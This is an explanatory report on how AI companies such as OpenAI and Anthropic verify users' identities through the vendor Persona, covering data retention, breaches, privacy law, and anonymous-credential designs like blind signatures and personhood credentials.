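Persona checks the document and sends the AI company a result, such as "verified", with supporting information. The AI company can usually also see whatever the user submitted, according to Persona's *Your identity matters. So does your privacy*. Anthropic, which can view the images on Persona's platform, says it doesn't copy them to its own systems.

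Persona may also collect information that the user never typed in. Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy*, dated April 2026, lists the user's IP address and device, how long the check took, and whether the user copied and pasted anything. It also lists data from phone companies, credit bureaus, utility companies, government databases and social media. Not every check uses all of these, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't specify in their verification instructions which ones their checks use.

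Persona names 20 subcontractors, three of which are its own foreign subsidiaries. Ten are required for its services, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and the database company Snowflake. The rest depend on what the client chooses. This optional group includes OpenAI and Anthropic, both listed for "data extraction and analysis". A model from one company might therefore read the text on an ID that a user submitted to the other, though it is unclear whether this happens.

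### How long do they keep it, and who can demand it?

Persona's clients decide how long it keeps their users' data, but Persona keeps face scans for no more than three years after the user's last interaction with it. It deletes all data from age checks as soon as it has an answer, unless the client tells it to keep some to deal with fraud.

OpenAI's limit is one year, according to Persona's chief executive, Rick Song. He gave the figure in emails that the security researcher vmfunc (2026) published in full in *the watchers, pt. 2*. OpenAI doesn't mention a time limit in its current verification instructions or name the vendor that holds the documents.

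Anthropic doesn't give a time limit in its instructions either. An earlier version of its text said Persona had to delete the data within limits Anthropic had set, but the current version omits that promise. A Claude user who reads both companies' pages can conclude only that Persona should delete the face scan within three years.

Anthropic will hand over verification data in response to valid legal demands. Persona may disclose face scans if a law requires it or a court issues a warrant or subpoena. To get a search warrant, police normally need to convince a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime, while a subpoena usually requires much less. Anthropic doesn't promise in its verification instructions to tell the user about a demand. vmfunc asked Persona whether police could get data about people whom a client had refused after Persona screened them, but Song didn't answer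 in the published replies.

Persona was handling some OpenAI users' details before OpenAI began verifying organizations in April 2025. Public records of security certificates show that a Persona service called "openai-watchlistdb" had existed since November 2023. Song said it compared names, birth dates and countries with government sanctions and warning lists, used no face scans and stored nothing. vmfunc could confirm the dates but not Song's description. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* does mention that OpenAI used Persona for sanctions screening. Song also said that more than 99 percent of matches in Persona's watchlist products, across all clients, are false alarms.

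### Why is this data riskier than a password?

A user can change a leaked password in a minute, but replacing a stolen passport changes its number and leaves the owner's name, date of birth and face the same. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that this is especially dangerous for people hiding from a violent partner or living under witness protection. They can't change their appearance enough to fool modern face-matching software.

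Thieves can also use a stolen driver's license to open a line of credit in the owner's name. A stolen image shouldn't pass a careful online check, which requires the physical card and a live face. But a forger can use a clear scan of both sides to print a fake card, so a breach at one verification company can make every other company's checks less reliable.

An ID check on an AI account also creates a risk of blackmail, because someone with the right access can then connect the user's conversations to a passport. The user may have asked about a diagnosis, an affair or unpaid taxes from an email address that doesn't contain their name. Persona holds the IDs of Anthropic's users and Anthropic holds their conversations, so a thief who breaks into only one company doesn't get both. But a thief could get both by stealing the login of an employee who has access to the IDs and the conversations.

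### Breaches that exposed identity documents

In 2025 hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of Discord, a chat platform. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Discord blamed a breach at 5CA, an outside service provider. Discord said in October 2025 that the incident affected only people who had contacted its customer support or safety teams.

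IDs sent to support staff are easy to overlook. A company that promises to delete IDs right after an automatic check may still have thousands of copies in old help requests. In its *Controller Privacy Policy*, Persona asks people with privacy questions not to send copies of their IDs, which is good advice for anyone using an AI company's help form.

Identity verification firms have had breaches. Techdirt's *Yet Another ID Verification Service Breached* (June 2024) describes one that exposed private information collected for Uber, TikTok and other companies.

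A much larger breach became public on September 1, 2026, when KrebsOnSecurity reported that a criminal marketplace called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driver's licenses. Brian Krebs, who writes KrebsOnSecurity, found his own license on Nexus, scanned in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light. He compared the times on his and other people's scans with their travel records, which led him to car rentals, a marijuana dispensary and finally IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks IDs for such businesses. The sellers said they had been copying new data for over a year, and nearly 400,000 more licenses appeared on Nexus in one day.

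IDScan confirmed a breach three days later. Its notice said that an outsider may have copied customer information from its cloud, possibly including names and license numbers, but did not say how many victims there were. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company had told search engines not to list the notice. The company also pointed out that full access to the data had required payment, and it offered potential victims free credit monitoring. The FBI opened an inquiry, and several people sued.

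The number of victims is still uncertain. IDScan later told state authorities that hackers had stolen at least 13 to 15 million licenses (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). A filing cited in *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) lists 13 million people. Someone who rented cars five times might appear in the marketplace five times, which could explain part of the gap. IDScan was still investigating.

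Nobody has publicly linked IDScan to OpenAI's or Anthropic's checks, and most of its known clients scan IDs in person. But IDScan held the same kind of images as Persona does. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* that on November 23, six members of Congress from both parties asked several verification companies how they manage and protect their data.

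### What the researchers found at Persona

Persona's incident in February 2026 was much less serious, because nobody is known to have stolen any documents. On February 16, vmfunc and two other researchers reported that anyone could read 2,456 files of Persona's code on a test server. The files were source maps, which turn the compressed code that runs in a visitor's browser back into readable code.

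Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, gives the company's account in *Post-incident review*. An engineer had set up the server on February 4 and left the source maps on to make debugging easier. Persona's security team learned of the researchers' post at 5:10 p.m. on February 16 and took the server down 24 minutes later. Harris says the server held no customer data and was separate from the systems that did. He admits that Persona had no clear rule against exposing source maps on test servers and no automatic scan to catch them.

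The code showed that Persona's software can run 269 checks, including one that compares a selfie with pictures of politicians and other public figures. But Persona said no client uses all 269, according to Malwarebytes' *[updated] Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), and Song said OpenAI doesn't use the public-figure product. Outsiders can't confirm either claim, because the code covers every feature Persona offers and doesn't show which ones a client has turned on.

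People online also went further than the evidence and concluded that Persona worked for the US immigration agency ICE, because the test server was called "onyx", which is also the name of a surveillance product used by ICE. Song denied it and said an engineer had named the server after a Pokémon. The researchers had found no mention of ICE in the code. Persona's staff received threats, and vmfunc removed engineers' names from the original post.

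Discord ended its test of Persona around this time, after less than a month. Its statements about the test are a reason to read deletion promises carefully. Discord said that in most cases vendors deleted IDs immediately after confirming the user's age, but according to an archived version of its own help page, Persona would keep them for up to seven days.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone, as it does to health records. A passport photo falls into this category only once software measures the face. The company then usually needs the person's explicit consent. Persona cites this consent as its legal basis for identifying Europeans by their faces when it acts on its own behalf.

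Consent is valid under the GDPR only if the person is free to refuse. A user who would lose a paid account by refusing a face scan may not be free to refuse, so an AI company would have a stronger case for relying on consent if it offered another method, such as checking a second document.

The GDPR also requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose, a rule called data minimization, and to keep it no longer than necessary. It doesn't set a number of days, so each company has to justify the period it chooses. Some organizations set short limits. Biometric Update's *UK lays out privacy policy for One Login identity verification* reports that the British government's login service deletes selfie biometrics after 30 days. Authenticating.com, a verification vendor, promises in its *Biometric Information Retention and Destruction Policy* to destroy face measurements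 within 24 hours of a one-time check and the photographs within 30 days. An AI company that kept a passport image for three years after a routine check would have trouble explaining why it needed so much longer.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act covers less, but users can sue to enforce it. A company must publish a schedule for destroying face scans and get a person's written consent before scanning their face. It must destroy each scan once the scan has served its purpose or three years after the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one, so negligently scanning 100,000 Illinois users without proper consent could cost $100 million.

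How long the company can keep the scan depends largely on why it was originally collected. If the purpose was to verify one person once, the company should delete the scan that day. If it was also to recognize banned users who return, the company can argue for keeping it for up to three years. The law covers measurements of the face but not ordinary photographs, so it may not help people whose license pictures were stolen.

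Large companies take this law seriously because so much money is at stake. In June 2026, a federal judge let a class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app go ahead (Bilyk, 2026, *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans*). An appeals court then refused to hear Apple's challenge to the class (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*). AI companies face such claims too. In October, an Illinois resident sued over SpaceXAI's chatbot, Grok, alleging that it kept faceprints from uploaded photos without written consent (MediaPost, 2026, *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy*). That case concerns image editing, not identity checks, and no court has ruled on the allegation.

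Persona's terms could make similar suits harder because they require US residents to bring any dispute individually, including disputes with Persona's clients for which Persona could be liable. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $1,000. In the published replies, Song did not answer a question about whether Persona had assessed its compliance with the Illinois law, though Persona's policy promises Illinois residents that it won't sell their scans.

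### What would a thief get?

Suppose a vendor checks 100,000 new people a month for an AI company. The table shows how many people's ID images a thief could steal, depending on how long the vendor keeps the images.

| Images kept for | Thief copies everything in one day | Intruder stays for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 3.6 million | 4.8 million |
| One year | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
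| 30 days | 100,000 | 1.3 million |
| Only until the check ends | Almost none | Up to 1.2 million |

Early deletion protects very well against a quick theft, but much less against an intruder who copies new images as they arrive, as the sellers of the IDScan data claimed to have done. A vendor therefore also has to detect intruders quickly.

Trade writers drew similar lessons from the IDScan breach. Arlazarov (2026), in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*, argues for systems in which outside companies receive and store less data. McConvey (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*, expects a new debate about replacing raw images with encrypted vaults or tokens (codes that stand in for the real details).

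| What the company or vendor keeps | What a thief gets | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| ID images and face scans | Material for forgery, fraud and tracking people by face | Nothing |
| Images for 30 days, then only the result | Images of recent applicants | Evidence for late appeals and old cases |
| Only a yes-or-no result | A list of accounts that passed | The ability to review a decision or name an offender |
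| Encrypted records that only the customer can unlock | Files that are useless without each customer's key | Access to the record if the customer refuses |

Persona already sells versions of the last two designs. Its Relay service checks the user's documents, sends the business an answer such as "pass" or "fail", and deletes the rest. Persona still sees the documents briefly, so users have to trust it to delete them.

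Persona Wallet lets users save identity details in an encrypted account that Persona can't read until the user unlocks it. But when a user shares those details with a business, the business gets its own copy, which it can keep under its own rules. If OpenAI accepted the wallet and stored a user's passport image for a year, a thief could still steal the image from OpenAI.

Leaving the data with customers may also reduce a company's legal risk. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim against Samsung because users of its phones and tablets hadn't plausibly alleged that the company had their data.

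### Why not delete everything at once?

Companies have fair reasons to keep some records. A user who says the software misread a license can't get a proper review if the vendor has deleted the picture. Records also help a company recognize banned customers who return, and they give investigators a name to follow up. Song says Persona's contracts allow clients to keep data only to combat fraud or to meet legal and audit requirements. He adds that Persona doesn't want to hold more than it must because the liability is too great.

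None of these reasons requires keeping every image for a year. Appeals require the image only until the deadline for appealing, which could be 30 days. Most users who pass will never appeal, so the vendor could delete their images sooner with their consent.

A company could recognize a returning passport by storing a code computed from its number instead of the number itself. A code computed from the number alone would be weak protection, because a computer can quickly try all billion possible nine-digit numbers. The company should mix in a secret key and store it somewhere else, so a thief would have to steal both the codes and the key. This won't catch a banned user who gets a new passport, but a face scan could. That is a reason to keep banned users' scans longer than everyone else's, where the law allows it.

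Investigators mostly need a name and a document number, which are less dangerous to leak than an image of the document. OpenAI normally deletes its abuse logs after 30 days, so an ID image kept for a year will often outlast the logs that would make it useful. It would be reasonable to keep names longer in the restricted programs, where misuse could do the most damage, and to delete the ID images of ordinary users soon after they pass verification.

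## Who needs anonymous access, and can it be kept?

Some people have good reasons to use an AI model without giving their name. A company can let them do so and still limit each person to one account, because cryptography allows a user to prove that they passed an ID check without revealing who they are. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer this option.

### Four people who would rather not say who they are

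Suppose a dissident in Vietnam uses an AI model to translate leaked court papers into English. The AI company then holds the papers, and if she has verified her identity, the company or its vendor also holds her name. Her government could try to get both with a legal demand, a bribed employee or a hack.

A journalist may publish under her own name but still need to hide who gave her the documents. Investigators who know which AI account is hers can ask the company for everything she uploaded. An account without her name is harder for them to find, but that won't help if the documents themselves identify the source.

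A patient who has just tested positive for HIV may worry mostly about an employer or relative finding out, or about a data breach. An account under a made-up name protects him fairly well as long as the company doesn't ask for his passport.

A researcher may want to check whether a model works for ordinary customers the way the company says it does. If the company knows which accounts belong to testers, it can give the testers better service or shut them out. The researchers who tested banks' KYC checks had to pose as customers for the same reason. An AI researcher may also need several accounts to compare how the company treats different users.

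### What human rights law says about anonymity

David Kaye, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, set out the legal case for anonymity in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2015). He wrote that journalists, researchers and lawyers rely on anonymity to protect themselves and their sources or clients. Some people can explore their religion or sexuality only if they can search the web securely.

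Kaye interprets the law as allowing a government to restrict anonymity only through a clear and public law, for a legitimate purpose such as national security, and only as far as necessary. The government must choose the least intrusive measure that would work, and it needs a very strong justification if the measure affects many people who pose no threat. Kaye urged governments not to require identification to use online services, and asked companies to consider the restrictions they already place on anonymity.

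Rights groups supported the report. According to Privacy International's *Encryption and Anonymity create “a zone of privacy online”*, the group published a companion booklet with ARTICLE 19 and a Harvard law clinic. ARTICLE 19 raised similar concerns in 2025 about China's national network identity.

A rule that ties everyone's use of AI to a real name would probably fail Kaye's test. A check limited to people who want a model to write exploits could pass, because it affects few people and addresses a specific danger. But Kaye's report isn't binding, and he wrote it mainly for governments, years before ChatGPT.

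Kaye also argued that the fear of exposure likely deters people from looking things up, but gave no figures. In 2016, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found some evidence of this. Visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the June 2013 revelations about American mass surveillance. Those readers had reason to fear a government and hadn't shown anyone an ID, so the finding is only a rough guide to what a patient would do after a passport check. Nobody appears to have measured whether people ask chatbots fewer sensitive questions after verifying their identity. AI companies could find out by comparing how often verified and unverified users raise topics such as health.

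### Is there a good case against anonymous access?

The most obvious objection to anonymity is that it also protects criminals. Kaye conceded this, but replied that police have other methods, such as wiretaps and location tracking, and often rely on anonymity in their own undercover work. AI companies have other methods too; Anthropic, for example, used network data and patterns of requests to trace distillation campaigns to particular laboratories.

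Those campaigns involved millions of requests, though. Someone who asks for one working exploit leaves far fewer traces, and a name may be the best lead investigators can get. That is a good reason to keep anonymous users away from the most dangerous abilities, but not from ordinary ones such as translation.

Another argument for ID checks is that most users have little anonymity to lose. Paying customers have usually given the company their card details, Claude users need a phone number to log in, and every request arrives from a network address. Kaye agreed that a pseudonym alone gives only superficial protection, because governments and skilled outsiders can work out who is behind it.

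A passport check therefore makes little difference to whether the police could find an ordinary subscriber. It makes much more difference for someone who has taken precautions, such as paying with a prepaid card and hiding their network address. It also lets investigators identify a subscriber without asking the bank or the phone company, and it may add a face scan, which a card payment doesn't include.

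Supporters of narrow checks can also point out that these checks leave most users alone today, but companies may be more likely to ask for ID from people who protect their anonymity. A dissident and a banned customer might both use Tor, which hides where traffic comes from by passing it through several servers. Porcelli (2026) notes in *Clear Human Web* that websites already challenge Tor users more often than almost anyone else.

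Anthropic lists "routine integrity checks" among its reasons for asking for ID but doesn't explain what triggers them. Such checks could seriously burden dissidents even if they don't affect most people. Companies could reduce the problem by promising not to demand ID merely because someone uses Tor.

### How a company can check a user without learning their name

An anonymous credential lets a user prove that they meet a condition, such as having passed an ID check, without revealing who they are. A simple kind relies on a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the 1980s for digital payments. A blind signature works like a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. An official checks the user's passport and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto a slip inside that the official never sees.

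Online, an issuer such as a government or bank checks the user's ID. The user's device picks a random number, called a token, and disguises it. The issuer signs the disguised token and sends it back. The device then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original token, and sends the token and signature to the AI company. The company can verify the signature but can't link it to the user's ID, even if the issuer hands over its records.

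This example uses small numbers to show the arithmetic. Every result below is the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer publishes 33 and 3, which anyone can use to check a signature, and keeps 7 secret for making signatures.

1. The user picks the token 4 and a secret blinding factor, 2.
2. The user cubes the blinding factor and multiplies it by the token: 2³ × 4 = 32. The issuer sees only the 32.
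3. The issuer raises 32 to its secret power. The remainder of 32⁷ is 32, so the issuer returns 32. (It returns the number it received only because the numbers are so small.)
4. The user removes the blinding factor by dividing by 2. In this arithmetic, that means multiplying by 17, because 2 × 17 = 34, which leaves 1. The result is 32 × 17 = 544, which leaves 16. This is the signature on the token.
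5. The AI company receives the token 4 and the signature 16. It cubes the signature: 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4. That matches the token, so the signature is genuine.

The method works because raising a number to the seventh power undoes cubing it. Signing 2³ × 4 therefore gives 2 × 4⁷, which the user divides by 2 to get 4⁷.

Suppose the issuer and the AI company later compare records. The issuer has a passport and the number 32, and the company has the token 4. But a user with token 5 and blinding factor 7 would also have sent the issuer 32, since 7³ × 5 leaves a remainder of 32. So 32 doesn't reveal which token the user blinded.

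Real keys are typically more than 600 digits long. Anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and use the factors to work out the secret number, but no known method can do this in a reasonable time with a large enough key. Real tokens are also long random numbers, and the software scrambles them before signing so that nobody can invent a signature and work backward to a matching token.

According to OONI's *Probe Security Without Identification*, Apple already uses blind signatures in a service that hides users' network addresses, and Google has used them in a VPN. To use them, an AI company would mainly need an issuer it trusted.

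A blind signature hides only the link between the token and the passport. If the issuer signs one token at 3:02 and the AI company sees a new customer at 3:03, both can guess who it is. Users can reduce this risk by collecting tokens well before they need them. The AI company still sees the user's network address, unless the user hides it with a tool such as Tor. It also reads every prompt, and a prompt can reveal who the user is, as when a patient pastes in a medical letter with his name on it.

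### Holding one person to one account

A company can refuse a token that someone has already used, and an issuer can limit how many tokens it signs for each person. But the company can't tell whether two tokens came from the same user. The tokens are fine for occasional questions, but the company can't use them to run accounts or enforce bans.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that proves its holder is a real person. Each issuer gives a person only one credential, and neither the issuer nor the services that accept it can track the holder across services.

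The user's device creates a secret key and a matching public key. After checking that the person hasn't already enrolled, the issuer lets them add the public key to a list of valid keys. To open an account, the device gives the company a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user holds the secret key to some entry on the list and reveals nothing else.

The device also combines the credential with the name of the service to compute a code called a nullifier. The same credential always produces the same code at OpenAI, so OpenAI could refuse a second account. It would produce a different code at Anthropic, so the two companies couldn't match the codes. The issuer can record that someone has used a particular passport to enroll without recording which credential that person received.

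Adler and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Microsoft, were mainly trying to help websites keep out fake accounts run by AI. They also want governments and standards bodies to encourage services that don't need a legal name to accept these credentials instead of ID. Ordinary AI accounts fit that description, because the company wants to stop one person from opening thousands of them and doesn't need to know who the person is to do that.

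People disagree about who should issue the credentials. The Canadian province of British Columbia already issues similar ones. World, a private eye-scanning project formerly called Worldcoin, has about 18 million verified people, according to Porcelli. Adler and colleagues disclose that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the company behind World, and say their paper doesn't endorse World. Tech Policy Press' *A landscape survey of private digital credentials* suggests that distrust of governments may help private issuers, which can offer to verify people without involving the state.

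Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out. This would matter a great deal to the dissident, whose own government could refuse her a credential. But a person could then get one credential from each issuer, so if OpenAI accepted five issuers, one person could open five accounts. That would still severely limit distillers, who have used thousands of accounts.

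### Bans, tracing and resale

To ban someone, the company blocks their code, and the person can't open another account with the same credential. They might still return with a credential from another issuer, or by telling their issuer that they lost the old one and getting a replacement. If the issuer replaces credentials too readily, bans won't last, but if it is too strict, an honest person who loses a phone also loses access to everything that requires the credential.

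Companies also couldn't share blacklists, for better or worse, because the same person has a different code at each company.

A credential doesn't give investigators a name. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone harmed by an AI agent can't sue its owner if nobody knows who the owner is. A designer could let a court unmask users, but someone would then have to keep the means of unmasking them, which a thief or a hostile government could try to obtain. Kaye made a similar objection to requiring people to deposit copies of their encryption keys. Restricted programs, where tracing matters most, should therefore keep asking for real names.

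Resale may be the hardest problem. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) studied Idena, an online network that gave each verified person one account and a share of its digital currency. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve six picture puzzles in the same two minutes, so that hardly anyone could do it for more than one account. Bots couldn't pass during the period studied.

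Idena also discouraged people from selling their accounts. It locked a fifth of each account's earnings, and withdrawing that money destroyed the account. A seller could do this after the sale, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

Operators got around this by hiring people instead of buying their accounts. The members kept solving the puzzles, while the operators held the members' secret keys and controlled the accounts. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least about 40 percent of all accounts, and the three largest controlled about 19 percent. Members could earn only $2 to $14 every few weeks, but that was enough to create the market. One of the study's authors founded Idena and two own its currency, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

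Unlike Idena, which paid its members, an AI service charges for accounts, but distillers would pay for them. The campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba made about 640,000 exchanges a day. If each verified person could make 100 exchanges a day, the same campaign would need 6,400 people. At $14 each, they would cost about $90,000 every few weeks, which a large AI company could easily afford.

*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that per-person limits work only if people can't resell or share their credentials and automated agents can't generate them. Issuers can tie a credential to one phone, make it expire quickly, or ask the holder to verify again from time to time. None of these stops a willing accomplice who verifies on schedule, as Idena's members did.

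People could also be forced to let someone else use their credentials. Ford (2020) warned in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* that digital identity systems leave people open to coercion as well as theft and exclusion. A violent partner, for example, could make someone hand over a phone and the credential on it.

The gray market's recruits show that passport checks have much the same weakness, though police can follow up on a recruit's name.

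### Paying for a model without an account

A credential does little to keep a user anonymous if they then pay with a card in their own name. Crapis and Buterin's *ZK API Usage Credits*, public by February 2026, proposes a way to pay for a model API without linking the requests to each other or to the user. The user deposits money once, for example $100 in a digital currency, and can then make many requests. For each one, the user's software proves that the deposit covers the cost without revealing whose deposit it is. If a request costs less than the maximum, the provider issues a refund that the user can spend later.

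The scheme uses a rate-limit nullifier to stop users from spending the same credit twice. Each request gives the provider one point on a line, and the line's height at x = 0 is the user's secret key. One point isn't enough to work out that height, and an honest user draws a new line for every request. Someone who spends a credit twice reveals two points on the same line. If the points are (1, 8) and (2, 11), the line rises by 3 at each step, so the secret key is 5. The provider can then use the key to claim the user's deposit.

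According to *PrivateX402*, a related proposal for payments by AI agents, the design also uses deposits to enforce the provider's usage policy. A user who asked for help with a crime could lose money without anyone learning their name. That might deter a petty scammer, but someone planning to rob a bank could accept losing the deposit because they expect to steal much more.

Readers of the proposal found gaps in it. One reply in the thread *ZK API Usage Credits* points out that the first deposit is public, so anyone can see which digital wallet sent it. The exchange that sold the currency has probably checked the wallet owner's ID. omarespejel, a former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, adds that the provider can see how long each answer is and how quickly it arrives. Over many requests, these details could show that the same person sent them all.

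Simpler services such as LLM-Tor already work. A user buys credits, and the software creates tokens that the service signs without seeing them. The software later spends the tokens over Tor, and the service passes each prompt to a model. LLM-Tor can identify who paid and handles the prompts, but it can't match a prompt to the user who paid for it.

The Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat* uses blind signatures to get a new access key for every chat session, so the provider can't link one conversation to the next or to the user. The project's creators are doctoral students at Stanford and the University of Michigan, according to Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*.

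These services would suit the patient well, because they separate his questions from his name and from each other. They are less suitable for the journalist, because the model provider still receives whatever she uploads, and a confidential document may identify its source even if the account is anonymous.

Anonymity services also make misuse harder for AI developers to handle. To Anthropic, such a service would look much like a transfer station, since both send requests from many hidden people through a few accounts. If one user misbehaved, Anthropic could block the prompt or the whole service, but not that user. If the service gave each user a stable code, as a personhood credential does, Anthropic could ban one person, but it could also link that person's conversations, which these services are designed to prevent. Developers and privacy engineers will have to choose between banning individuals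 and keeping their conversations unlinked. For everyday questions, it seems reasonable to give up the bans.

### The EU digital identity wallet

The digital identity wallets the EU is building could become the largest source of anonymous credentials. These phone apps hold official documents such as an identity card or driver's license. A 2024 law requires every member country to offer one to its residents for free, though residents don't have to use it.

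EU countries have until December 24, 2026 to deliver a digital identity wallet, and most will miss the deadline. Only three of the 27 had delivered one by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that the European Commission was still working on certification requirements in early December. Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official responsible for digital policy, said practically no country would be ready and expected the wallet to arrive in the first half of 2027.

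The wallet doesn't make its users anonymous by default. A user can prove they hold an official identity without showing a name or birth date, but the wallet still has to present a signed credential, which websites can recognize if they see it again. A country can prevent websites from matching credentials by issuing each person many single-use copies, but the issuer could still recognize each copy if a website shared it. Zero-knowledge proofs would solve this, but Porcelli says they aren't yet ready to use with the wallet in the way an anonymous web would need. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups warn the system could make Europeans easier to track.

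Companies that want to request information from a wallet also have to register, under rules that apply from December 24. Porcelli therefore proposes putting one registered issuer between the wallets and the websites. The issuer would check that a person holds an official identity and then sign a limited number of blind tokens, which any website could accept without registering.

The EU's age-verification system already works partly like this. A provider gives the user's app a batch of proofs of age, and websites can check them without registering. In April 2026 the Commission urged member countries to make the system available by the end of the year.

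Porcelli admits that the design doesn't hide network addresses, so users would still need Tor, and that it can't firmly enforce a per-person limit until the wallet restricts each person to one pseudonym at the issuer. People could also rent out their tokens.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't currently accept digital IDs, so a European with a working digital ID wallet can't use it to pass either company's ID check. If the companies start accepting these wallets, they should ask only for proof that the user is a real person whenever that is all they need, because a wallet that sent the user's full name every time wouldn't be anonymous.

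### Four kinds of access compared

| Access | What it helps prevent | What it reveals to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Full ID | Repeat accounts under the same identity, and misuse by people afraid of being traced | A legal name and perhaps a face, which it can connect to every prompt |
| Pseudonymous: an email address or phone number, and usually a card | Casual repeat accounts | Contact and payment details, which often lead to a name, and a history of prompts |
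| Credential-based | Large numbers of accounts, and a quick return after a ban if the credential carries a stable code | That the user passed a check, and either separate prompts or a history under a code |
| Unchecked | Only what filters and other monitoring can catch | Prompts |

In every row, the provider also sees the user's network address unless the user hides it. None of the four prevents a verified person from lending or renting out access.

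Full ID makes sense for restricted work such as writing exploits. For everyday use, a credential would give a company most of the protection of a passport check. The company could start by offering it to users whose accounts it has flagged, as an alternative to uploading an ID.

That would help the patient and, if she could get a credential from an issuer she trusted, the dissident. For the most sensitive papers, the dissident and the journalist would be safer running a downloaded model on their own machines, even if it was somewhat less capable. The researcher still couldn't compare several accounts, because the credential would limit each person to one. Companies could let an independent body open a fixed number of test accounts without disclosing to the companies which accounts were tests.
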